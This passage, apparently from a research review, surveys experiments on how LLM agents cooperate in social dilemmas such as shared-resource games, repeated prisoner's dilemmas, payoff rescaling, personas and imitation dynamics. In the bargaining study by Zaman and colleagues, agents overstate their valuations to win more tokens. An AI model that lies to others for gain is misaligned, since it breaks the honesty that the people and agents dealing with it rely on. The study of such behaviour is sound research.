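The agents preserved the reserve as long as it could cover their demand, and overused it once it could not. Agents that did not react to the changed incentive at all could produce the same pattern. A group that drew 11 kWh every round would sustain the reserve in the first two conditions and drain it in the other two. By the regrowth formula, the reserve would run out in the tenth round of the harshest condition. The actual groups took longer, about 14 rounds on average with Grok, 17 with Gemini and 20 with GPT. They must have held back somewhat or shared some of their surplus when restraint became more valuable, but too little to avoid nearly emptying the reserve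 in 29 of the 30 runs.

Self-interest would have justified more restraint from the agents, provided they gave enough weight to the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed what self-interested optimisers would do under the same rules for a given discount factor, the number by which an outcome's value is multiplied for each round of delay. At 0.95, service ten rounds from now counts for 60% as much as service today, and the optimisers preserved the reserve in all four conditions. At 0.90, it counts for 35%, and the optimisers' reserve gaps in the two scarce conditions were 35.6% and 58.2%, almost the same as Grok's.

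The agents never saw a discount factor, so the match does not prove that they cared little about the future. They may instead have planned poorly or misunderstood how the reserve regrows. Gemini's results support this explanation, because its gap in the harshest condition fell from 45.5% to 10.2% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort. But more reasoning did not help GPT or Grok. Slow regrowth itself did not cause the gaps, because they grew to between 63% and 72% when the researchers restored fast regrowth and raised demand in proportion.

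### How much the future counts

In a repeated game, an agent has more reason to cooperate if it expects many more rounds. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested this with a donation game, in which an agent can give up some of its own payoff to benefit another and agents gossip about one another's conduct. The discount factor, which sets how much future rounds count, was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. Cooperation rose with the discount factor in most models, especially those trained to reason at length.

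Results from games with an uncertain end are less consistent. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chance of a game ending after each round rose from 10% to 75%, cutting its expected length from 10 rounds to 1.3. Google's Gemini responded as theory predicts and defected unconditionally at 75%. OpenAI's model did the reverse and cooperated unconditionally. Tewolde and colleagues found that the chance of another round made no difference to cooperation in repeated games. When agents instead saw records of one another's reputations, they cooperated more if future rounds were less likely, even though they then had less incentive to protect their reputations.

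Cooperating in a known last round can't bring any later gains, so an agent that cares only about its payoff should defect. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but notes that it may just not apply the reasoning that would lead it to defect.

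These differences between models are large compared with most effects of changing the payoffs. With the same prompt and payoffs, overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. An experiment on a single model therefore provides very little evidence about how agents in general respond to incentives.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) offers an explanation for why some agents respond only partly to the future. Versions of Qwen 2.5 contributed more in a public goods game when the prompt described an indefinite number of rounds than when it gave a fixed number. But they did not contribute less in the last round, even when the prompt identified it. Teo concludes that the models recognise a type of game and play the way they associate with it, instead of calculating what this particular game rewards. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden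 switch in the tenth round suggests that this explanation doesn't hold for every newer model.

The future also matters when cooperation requires a sacrifice now and brings a return only later. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* describes a game in which a group earns nothing until it has invested enough. Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B left the investing to others and their group stalled, while groups running on Llama3-8B reached the profitable stage. Extra incentives could fail during the early phase, when resources were scarce. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen's stronger reasoning, but these two small models come from different companies and differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that.

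### The same game in different units

All the changes so far gave agents a reason to act differently. Han and colleagues instead made a change that gives them none. Their prisoner's dilemma uses penalties, which the agents have to keep as low as possible. One agent receives:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 10 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 6 |

Defecting saves 2 if the partner cooperates and 4 if the partner defects. If every penalty is a hundred times smaller, defecting saves 0.02 or 0.04. The savings look trivial, but so do all the other amounts in the game, and there is nothing else for the agent to spend its effort on. More generally, if action a has a higher expected utility than action b, then for any positive number λ,

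λ·U(a) > λ·U(b).

The multiplication therefore preserves every preference between actions, including risky ones, and every Nash equilibrium. Adding up the penalties over ten rounds does not change this. In the game with similarity scores, multiplying the payoffs by ten means comparing 20s with 10 instead of 2s with 1, so the threshold stays at 50%.

This gives the test an unusual advantage, because the effect should be exactly zero for an agent that cares only about the stated penalties. Most other changes to a prompt could reasonably affect behaviour, so nobody can say in advance how large their effect should be. People do not always show zero effect either, but according to Han and colleagues, the size of the stakes usually affects them modestly, mainly when the stakes are large compared with their income.

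In each game, two copies of the same model played ten rounds within a story about a criminal interrogation. Each copy had a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish, and was told the number of rounds but not the other's persona. The researchers tested five models with prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, at ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original penalties. With four ordered pairings of personas and ten repetitions of every combination, this made 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

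The table shows each model's lowest and highest average cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns show the effect of the persona, which is the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points. The small scales are 0.01 and 0.1, where every penalty in the prompt is 1 or less.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range (points) | Persona effect, small scales | Persona effect, larger scales |
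|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Chance alone would make the highest and lowest rates differ somewhat. To test whether it could explain the observed gaps, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. The shuffles almost never produced gaps that large, even for Claude.

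The models' cooperation rates moved in different directions as the penalties grew. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales. GPT also cooperated more, while Qwen3 cooperated slightly less. The pooled rate across the five models varied by only 15.4 points, less than the individual rates of Gemini, GPT and Grok, so averaging hides much of the difference between models. Most of the change occurred at or below the original scale, and the models showed no common pattern above it.

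As the penalties grew, play in most of the models also resembled simple textbook strategies less closely. At every payoff scale, an agent's own last move predicted its next move better than its partner's last move did, and Qwen3 was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. This weakens the usual incentive to cooperate in repeated games, which depends on the partner cooperating in return.

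### When a selfish persona produces more cooperation

The effect of a persona depended on the scale. In Gemini, the cooperative persona lowered cooperation by 45.6 points at the two smallest scales and raised it by 22.4 points at the others, an interaction of 68 points. The effect also reversed in Claude. In GPT, the cooperative persona lowered cooperation at the small scales and had almost no effect at the larger ones. Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more under the selfish persona at every scale.

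Han and colleagues don't claim to know why. They suggest that the fixed text of the prompt may influence models more when the numbers are small, that models may process small decimals differently, that companies train their models differently, and that models may have learned a distorted version of how people react to stakes. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Because the payoffs were written as penalties, another possible explanation is that the agents mistook them for rewards. To an agent that made this mistake, two defectors would appear to earn 6 each and two cooperators only 2 each, while an agent that cooperated with a defector would appear to earn 10 and leave the defector with nothing. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the option that the researchers count as cooperation is now the selfish one. The agent would therefore "cooperate" more under a selfish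 persona, as Qwen3 and Grok did.

The experiment did not test this by presenting the game with rewards instead of penalties. Han and colleagues checked that their program scored the two options correctly, but that does not show whether the models understood them. In an earlier experiment that used the same penalties at three scales, Huynh and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising its penalties when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the scale was 0.1. If Qwen3 made the same mistake throughout, its agents followed their personas closely and only misread the figures.

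The Arabic and Chinese prompts can cause this confusion because they list the outcomes as penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues took these templates from an earlier project and deliberately left them unchanged. The flaw is the same at every scale, so it cannot by itself produce the differences between scales within a language, although it may make a model more sensitive to scale. It rules out simple conclusions about Arabic or Chinese as languages. It also can't fully explain the sensitivity to scale, since four of the five models reacted most strongly to scale in English.

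The experiment also doesn't separate the size of a number from how it is written. An agent reads 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1 at the smallest scale, and 0, 2, 6 and 10 at the original scale. The smallest scale has lower penalties, but it also uses decimal points and numbers that models rarely encounter in such games. Any of these differences could affect the agent's behavior.

The length of the agents' answers may also matter. Each model produced about 80,000 output tokens (short pieces of text) for 40,000 decisions, or about two per decision, which is enough to name an option but not to work through the penalties first.

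Kundu and colleagues did let their agents write out their reasoning, and the five models they tested behaved much the same when all payoffs were multiplied by 3 or 10. But they used no fractions, and with ten samples per setting they would have missed small changes. The larger scales had no consistent effect in Han and colleagues' data either, so the two studies are compatible, and neither supports the claim that models always or never react to scale.

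Kundu and colleagues also replaced the payoff numbers with a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. The pattern of cooperation stayed broadly the same, though agents cooperated less near the threshold. Their written reasoning shows that the pattern held because they filled in the missing payoffs themselves, usually with the standard figures. Rewording the similarity score had a larger effect on some models. When it was stated as a difference, such as "20% different" instead of the equivalent "80% similar", Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. Gemini and GPT hardly changed.

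### Penalties that enter the score

Zaman and colleagues compared incentives with instructions in several games. In Bargaining, two copies of a model divide 100 tokens in proportion to the valuations they state. If an agent's true valuation is 10 and the other agent states 100, the first gets 9 tokens by being honest and 50 by also claiming 100. The researchers counted an overstatement of more than 10% as a lie, and set the penalty for misstatement at 0, 80 or 250. A penalty of 80 cancelled the gain from lying in the most unequal pairs, and 250 made lying a certain loss. In Village Commons, they instead varied how strongly the wording of the prompt stressed the incentive, and built no penalty into the scoring.

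The researchers also varied the framing in both games, from instructions that forbade manipulation to ones that permitted it. They reported each effect as a slope, which is how much behaviour changed from one level of a setting to the next, averaged over six models.

| Game | Incentive | Effect of incentive | Effect of framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Built into the scoring | 0.250 | 0.112 |
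| Village Commons | Restated in words | 0.054 | 0.168 |

The incentive had about twice the effect of the framing in Bargaining, but only about a third of the framing's effect in Village Commons. Zaman and colleagues warn against comparing slope sizes across games, so the ratios within each game are safer evidence than the drop from 0.250 to 0.054. Comparing the ratios is still imperfect because the games differ in more than the penalty. Bargaining measures lies between two copies of a model, while Village Commons measures how much one agent withholds from a group of six. A cleaner test would use a single game and change only whether the penalty counts.

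The average also hides that one model, Llama, barely responded to the penalty. Its slope in Bargaining was −0.022, while the other five models had slopes between about −0.16 and −0.40 (a negative slope means less lying as the penalty rises). Llama was the only one of the six without extended reasoning, which fits the idea that an agent must work out what a penalty implies before it can respond.

In Bargaining, the agents also learned about the penalty only through text. Unlike a reminder that an outcome matters, though, that text described a rule they could use to calculate their scores.

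### Outcomes that models say they prefer

Points and penalties may be weak incentives because a model has no use for them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, instead tried incentives drawn from outcomes that the models had ranked highly. They asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, or adopting one policy or another, and used these choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. The estimates predicted 94% of held-out choices, so the preferences were consistent.

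The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. For each task, they compared the text a model wrote when offered an outcome it had ranked highly with the text it wrote when offered one it had ranked low. Three language models judged the two texts without knowing which was which.

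The judges preferred the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could do better work, though. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, and 25 of the 28 combinations improved reliably. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

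This result may not apply to cooperation, because the task was writing rather than a social dilemma and the sponsor's money was fictional. The models did respond to harmful consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred their work over work with no stated consequence only 40.5% of the time, even with outright refusals removed. The researchers had chosen causes that the models' training had probably taught them to avoid. The prompts also never told the models to bring about the outcomes they preferred. A stated preference may affect what a model does only when the prompt includes such an instruction, as is often the case with payoffs.

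## How far do instructions to be selfish or prosocial move cooperation, and does the shift last?

Instructions to be selfish or prosocial usually move agents' cooperation in the intended direction, although Han and colleagues found models that cooperated more under a selfish persona. The size of the change varies widely. With one recent model, the gap in cooperation between cooperative and aggressive instructions was 98 percentage points against one type of opponent and 2 points against another. Whether the change lasts depends on who can drop the instruction. When simulated users could copy whoever earned more, most abandoned prosocial instructions in large groups but often kept them in small ones.

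### Early evidence from GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell wrote three role descriptions each for altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish characters, and tried them on three versions of GPT-3.5. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give another, who has no say. The table shows the average share of rounds in which agents cooperated and the average share of the money they gave away.

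| Role | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

In both games, selfish roles made agents less cooperative and cooperative roles made them more so, but the roles had less effect in the direction agents already leaned. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish roles lowered cooperation by 15 points from the control group, while cooperative roles raised it by only 6. In the dictator game, cooperative roles raised giving by 20 points, while selfish roles lowered it by 13.

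The cooperative roles worked roughly as intended, since these agents cooperated more with partners who cooperated. In two of the three model versions, the competitive roles kept cooperation below 40% whatever the partner did. Phelps and Russell expected the altruistic agents to cooperate even with a partner who always defected, but only the newest version did so, and the older two became less generous. They also expected the selfish agents to cooperate as little as possible with everyone, but in the older versions these agents cooperated more with cooperative partners. These models are obsolete, but later experiments also found that a role's effect depends on the opponent.

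### Habits that a persona has to overcome

Some models cooperate so readily that a persona has little effect. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave twenty personas to four small open-weight models. Each agent chatted with a partner running on GPT-4.1 mini and played fifteen rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in Portuguese. Half of the personas were self-interested, distrustful or emotionally volatile, such as a charming 28-year-old who is always looking for profit. Both players still cooperated in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Two of the four models, Phi-4 and Ministral 3, cooperated in every round of most sessions.

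The trusting and dutiful personas cooperated most consistently. The two "analytical" personas were more likely to exploit the partner, but two characters are too few to support a conclusion about analytical people. The personas described a character but didn't give the agent a goal, so a model could play a profit-minded salesman who cooperates because steady cooperation earns a good payoff over fifteen rounds.

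An explicit aim may work where a description doesn't. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested an explicit aim in a collective-risk game. Six agents start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. Four of the five models contributed even when p was zero, where any contribution is a loss.

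Models kept making these contributions when neutral wording replaced phrases such as "climate account" and the statement that the group "must" reach its target. Most models contributed less when an added opening told the agent to care only about its own final cash. But this instruction did not make most of them respond to the risk of catastrophe. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little when a catastrophe was unlikely and a fair share when it was likely. Several models could correctly say which strategy paid more at a given risk, yet their contributions hardly changed with the risk. An agent told to pursue its own payoff may therefore become less generous without calculating which contribution would earn it the most.

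### One instruction in three games

The experiment by Willis and colleagues shows most clearly how the effect of an instruction depends on the game. Three models wrote coded strategies for a public goods game, a common-pool resource game and a collective-risk game. In this version of the collective-risk game, an agent that does not contribute keeps 1 unit, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. Each model wrote 512 strategies per game under a "Collective" attitude and 512 under a "Selfish" one, for a total of 9,216.

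The researchers measured cooperation by running every strategy against all possible opponent behaviour in a four-player, seven-round game. The effect in the table is the Collective rate minus the Selfish rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Game | Collective | Selfish | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Public goods | 68% | 8% | 60 |
| | Collective risk | 79% | 19% | 60 |
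| | Common pool | 51% | 28% | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Public goods | 39% | 14% | 25 |
| | Collective risk | 70% | 22% | 48 |
| | Common pool | 33% | 12% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Public goods | 67% | 9% | 58 |
| | Collective risk | 91% | 24% | 67 |
| | Common pool | 67% | 15% | 52 |

The instructed attitude changed cooperation in the intended direction in all nine comparisons, by 21 to 67 points. The size of the effect depended on the game, so a result from one game is weak evidence about another. For Claude, the effect was well over twice as large in the public goods game as in the common-pool game, while GPT's response varied less.

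These percentages come from a test that gives equal weight to zero, one, two or three opponents having cooperated in the previous round, not from observed play. A strategy that cooperates only if all three opponents did so will cooperate in about a quarter of the cases, and one that needs a single cooperator will do so in about three quarters. Yet four copies of either strategy will cooperate in every round if they all begin by cooperating. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies most resembled the stricter rule, while Claude's and GPT's most resembled the looser one. Gemini's 39% therefore partly reflects the conditions its strategies set for cooperating, and a group of its agents might cooperate more often than that.

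The measure also gives most of its weight to the seventh and last round, because 4,096 of the 5,461 possible histories lead up to it. Almost all Selfish strategies defect in that round. Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated more than the other models' in every earlier round of the public goods game, but this hardly affects the average.

The smaller effects in the common-pool game make sense because even a selfish agent benefits from sparing a stock that it will harvest again, as in GovSim. Claude's Selfish strategies harvested heavily at first and more sparingly later, probably because they had run the stock down. Willis and colleagues found that strategies for this game responded mostly to the remaining stock rather than to the other players' behaviour.

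The effect also depended on the wording of the instruction. In every game, seven of the eight adjectives that defined the two attitudes produced strategies closest to those from the other adjectives for the same attitude. The exception was "collective". In the common-pool game, all three models wrote "collective" strategies that were closer to the Selfish ones than to those they wrote when asked to be altruistic, benevolent or prosocial. An experiment that used only this word would have found a much smaller effect.

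### What a selfish majority costs

In GovSim, adding one greedy newcomer reduced the number of surviving runs. Willis and colleagues varied the share of selfish agents from none to all in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with 200 draws of strategies for each mixture. They measured welfare as the group's total earnings, scaled from 0% (the lowest possible total) to 100% (the highest).

Welfare generally fell as the selfish share grew, but not linearly. In the public goods game, groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well until the Collective share dropped to around 40%, and then welfare collapsed. Conditional cooperation can explain this threshold. Strategies that cooperate only if enough others do will keep cooperating despite some defectors, but stop when too few others cooperate. GPT groups with a selfish majority earned almost the lowest total possible. Gemini groups did well even when every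 strategy was Selfish, because those strategies often began by cooperating.

In the collective-risk game, more prosocial instructions did not always raise welfare. Welfare is highest when exactly half of the group contributes, so groups made up mostly of Collective strategies wasted contributions. Claude groups reached high welfare with about 40% Collective strategies, GPT groups with about 45% and Gemini groups with about 50%.

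Gemini's advantage disappeared in the common-pool game when the group grew. With four agents, it managed the stock well in any mixture of strategies, so a test at that size would have missed the problem. With 64, even a group of only Collective strategies achieved just half of the possible welfare, while Claude and GPT groups with the same instruction did well at every size.

### When users copy whoever earns more

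So far the instructions stay in place however badly they pay. Willis and colleagues then let simulated users change them. Each of 512 users has an agent defined by one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, the agents play at least four games in randomly drawn groups. Each user then compares earnings with one other user, picked at random. User i copies user j's model and attitude with probability

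p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ))),

where πᵢ and πⱼ are the two users' earnings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β is the strength of selection. In the main experiment β is 1. If user i earned 0.4 and user j earned 0.6, then i copies j with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or about 55%. If j had earned 0.4 and i 0.6, the probability would be 45%. A single comparison barely favours the better earner, but the simulation runs for 2,000 generations, so small advantages add up. Each user's model and attitude also have a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random, which keeps any choice from disappearing for good.

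The table shows the average share of users with Collective agents over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. If both attitudes always led to the same payoff, that share would average half.

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
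| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, the Collective share fell to between 9% and 19%, and welfare to between 4% and 23%. The 23% was in the collective-risk game, where a group that size scores 24% even if nobody contributes, so it doesn't indicate partial success. The baseline is that high because the lowest possible total occurs when the group misses its target by one contributor and all the contributions are wasted. In small groups, many users kept the Collective attitude in the public goods and common-pool games. Most did not in the collective-risk game, though welfare was still much higher than in large groups.

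Willis and colleagues attribute the better results to group selection. A user with a Collective agent earns less than the selfish members of the same group, but groups made up entirely of Collective agents earn more than other groups. If half of the population is Collective, about one in sixteen groups of four will consist only of Collective agents, while a group of 64 almost never will.

Group size also changes the payoffs. When contributions are doubled, a player in the public goods game gets back half of each unit they contribute in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. A selfish attitude therefore has a larger advantage in the larger group even before any imitation. Because the experiment changes group size without holding the return constant, it doesn't show how much of the collapse comes from the worse return and how much from the loss of uniform groups.

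The results depend on the strength of selection, β. With β at 0.25, the Collective share in groups of 64 settled between 23% and 36%. With β at 4, it fell to between 3% and 6%. Letting agents play four times as many games per generation made little difference. In one case under strong selection, selfish instructions did no harm. In the common-pool game with groups of four, the Collective share fell to 12% when β was 4, yet welfare reached 94%, because 87% of users had switched to selfish Gemini agents, which conserve the stock in small groups.

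The strategies are fixed, but they can react to how many others cooperated. The agents cannot communicate or tell one another apart, so they cannot make agreements, build reputations or punish a particular defector. Willis and colleagues present the outcome as a warning about large groups, not a forecast. Tewolde and colleagues likewise doubt that encouraging models to be prosocial will withstand real incentives, so they test changes to the rules of the game.

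### Smaller groups and larger populations

Selection does not always favour selfish agents. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, also had models write strategies and turn them into code, but for a two-player prisoner's dilemma lasting 1,000 rounds. The attitudes were aggressive, cooperative and neutral. In populations of twelve, agents that earned more were more likely to spread their attitude, until all twelve shared one.

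When runs started with four agents of each of the three attitudes, the aggressive attitude took over in 2% to 27% of them, depending on the model and the style of the prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When eight of the twelve agents were aggressive at the start, it took over in at most 65% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance. It did better when the simulation reversed 10% of moves at random, because an accidental defection can provoke retaliation between cooperative agents. With both these random reversals and an aggressive majority at the start, it took over in 52% to 77% of runs.

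Aggression usually failed because it earned little once opponents stopped cooperating. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies earned 3 points a round with one another, while its aggressive strategies earned only about 1.1 against them. Against a cooperative opponent, the cooperative strategies cooperated in every round and the aggressive ones in 2.5% of rounds. Against an aggressive opponent, the rates were 2.6% and 0.6%. The instruction to cooperate had almost no visible effect there because the strategies it produced depended on how the opponent played.

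With two players, retaliation harms only the defector, but in an anonymous group of 64, an agent that stops contributing harms everyone, including the remaining cooperators. This difference could explain why the two studies reached opposite results, although Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the way attitudes spread is responsible.

Huynh and colleagues had whole models, rather than instructions, compete on their earnings from collective-risk games. They varied the size of the population while keeping groups at six. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because all six agents faced the same catastrophe and whoever contributed less had more left. When 30 agents met in randomly drawn groups of six and the risk was moderate or high, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share. Agents in failing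 groups then earned less than agents in other groups, and free-riding was no longer a reliable advantage.

Cooperation therefore falls when users compare earnings within one group, or when groups are so large that they all contain a similar mix of agents. A large population does not by itself reduce cooperation.

Selection can also act on advice instead of a fixed menu of instructions. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the higher-earning half of a population survived each generation and advised new agents on strategy. Over ten generations of a donation game, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Some of this change may have come from how each model rewrites advice, because a model that makes every strategy slightly kinder would raise cooperation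 even without selection. Willis and colleagues avoid this problem because their users draw new strategies from a set the models wrote before the simulation began.

### Starting personas that agents can rewrite

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents could abandon their instructions. Ten agents fished in a shared lake, each starting with a one-line strategy, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for altruistic agents or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant" for selfish ones. In every round, the agents saw one another's effort and earnings, could pay to punish someone, rewrote their own strategy, and voted on a community policy. Nobody told them how earnings depended on effort or gave them a limit like the one in GovSim's universalization sentence.

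Gupta and colleagues ran seven models in altruistic, mixed and selfish groups for up to 50 rounds, ten times per condition. A run ended early if the fish ran out or any agent starved. The starting mixture accounted for about 2% of the variation in survival time, whether the fish regrew slowly or quickly. The choice of model accounted for 6% when they regrew slowly and 28% when they regrew quickly. At the end of the runs, the agents' written strategies also differed more between models than between altruistic and selfish starts.

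The small average combines opposite effects, because a prosocial instruction helps only when the situation requires restraint. In the slow lake, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) survived longer with altruistic starts, while the smaller models collapsed early regardless of how they started. In the fast lake, smaller models often survived longer with selfish starts, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little to live on.

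The opening instruction can lose its influence on the policies that agents adopt. In two examples from the fast lake, groups of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents both began with a policy of maximum fishing effort. Experience of the lake led both groups to cut effort to 60%, the DeepSeek group by round 10 and the GPT-4o group by round 30.

Gupta and colleagues then removed the agents' ability to see successful peers, to vote on a policy, or both. Groups with neither survived for 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 across all conditions. Groups that could only see successful peers did little better, averaging 17.6 rounds. Groups that could only vote averaged 27.1 rounds, and 38.2 when the agents had started out selfish. Learning from high earners can spread overfishing, because the agent with the largest catch looks most successful until the fish run out.

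The paper is inconsistent about punishment. The text describes selfish agents as punishing less and altruistic agents as punishing more, but the parameter table gives selfish agents a 40% to 50% chance of punishing a violation and altruistic agents at most 10%. In the table, agents also lose nothing by punishing, which would remove the usual reason for a selfish agent to leave punishment to others. These parameters apply only to the simple rule-based agents that the researchers used to check their simulation. The language-model agents received the one-line strategies, none of which mentions punishment, and decided for themselves whom to punish. The inconsistency therefore does not affect the results above, but it makes the rule-based comparison of altruistic and selfish agents hard to interpret.

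### Generous neighbours instead of instructions

A group's cooperation can also shift without any new instruction if some members always cooperate. Hu and colleagues placed zero, one or two "anchoring agents" in groups of ten. These were scripts that put all their wealth into a public good in every round. The remaining agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Contributions were tripled and split equally among the ten, so a contributor got back 0.3 of every token contributed, with or without anchors.

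Without anchors, agents typically began by contributing about 55% of their wealth, and the share then fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Adding one anchor nearly stopped the decline, and adding two made the share rise by about 1 point a round. Showing every agent's contribution by name, instead of only the group average, helped about as much as adding one anchor. Gemini agents responded most strongly.

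Hu and colleagues argue that the anchors made the agents behave better without making them more altruistic. They compared each agent's prediction of the others' average contribution with what the agent gave. In groups with two anchors, agents underestimated the others by 5 points more than in groups without anchors, and gave about 4 points less relative to their own predictions. The researchers interpret this as free-riding on the anchors.

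Arithmetic alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose every ordinary agent gives 50% in both kinds of group. Without anchors, the others give 50% on average. With two anchors, the average rises to 61%, because seven of the nine others give 50% and two give 100%. An agent that still gives 50% now appears to be holding back, although its behaviour has not changed. If it predicts an average of 56%, it will also appear pessimistic.

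An eleventh round gives better evidence. Each agent played once with "9 new strangers" and no anchors, keeping only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. Agents from groups with anchors gave no more than agents from groups without them. The choice of model made a much larger difference. Gemini agents gave generously, DeepSeek agents gave about 4 of their 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 agents gave very little.

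Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had not internalised a norm. The test was demanding, though, because the model's weights never changed and nearly all of its record of the first ten rounds was gone, so any lasting effect had to pass through the summary. This may have happened in one case. GPT-4.1 agents gave about 2 tokens more to the strangers if they had played with two anchors and visible contributions, but with three runs per condition and many combinations tested, that result could easily be due to chance.

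## When a persona conflicts with the payoffs, which does the agent follow?

An agent's persona can conflict with its payoffs, as when it plays an environmental activist in a game where campaigning does not raise its payoff. Manoranjan and Gaikwad built games of this kind. When the payoffs favoured an outcome that was bad for the environment, groups with personas almost never settled on it. The researchers conclude that identity overrides incentives, but their data support a weaker claim. The personas kept whole groups from following the payoffs, although agents with personas still seem to have reacted to the payoffs once they could see them.

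In MoralSim, a simulation by Backmann and colleagues, the payoffs conflicted with the morality of a situation rather than with a persona. Whether agents followed the payoffs varied with the model and the game. In one case, an agent that had always cooperated almost never did so when it faced a risk of bankruptcy.

### Four stakeholders, one decision each

In each of Manoranjan and Gaikwad's games, an industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, a government regulates or does not, an activist campaigns or saves its resources, and a citizen buys green products or cheap ones. All four agents run on the same model and choose once, without seeing one another's choices. The researchers call the outcome a green transition if all four take the environmental option and a tragedy of the commons if none does.

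In each of the 53 scenarios, one of these two outcomes is a Nash equilibrium. It is the green transition in 41 scenarios and the tragedy in the other 12. One of the 41 describes a worldwide carbon tax that costs polluting producers $30 billion a year, more than they earn, while credits and rebates make clean production four times more profitable. In one of the 12, a trade embargo cuts off the imported parts that clean production needs, and polluting factories earn seven times their normal profits.

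The paper gives the industrialist's payoffs for a tragedy-favouring scenario about a debt crisis. Polluting earns between 9.5 and 15 points and clean production earns between −0.5 and 3, so polluting is the better choice whatever the others do. The industrialist also earns 15 points in the tragedy and only 3 in the green transition. For this player, at least, the game is not a social dilemma, because universal cooperation would leave it worse off.

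The researchers gave the agents either a persona or a bare player number, and showed them either the payoff table or only the story. The personas are less one-sided than the roles suggest. The industrialist is told "You prefer profitability and flexibility, but repeated scandals could invite harsh regulation", and the activist is told that campaigning uses up resources but can shift policy. Four open-weight models played every scenario five times in each condition, giving 205 runs per condition in the green-favouring scenarios and 60 in the others. The table shows how often the four choices formed an equilibrium.

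| Scenarios | Model | Persona, story only | Persona, table shown | No persona, story only | No persona, table shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy-favouring | Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Green-favouring | Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
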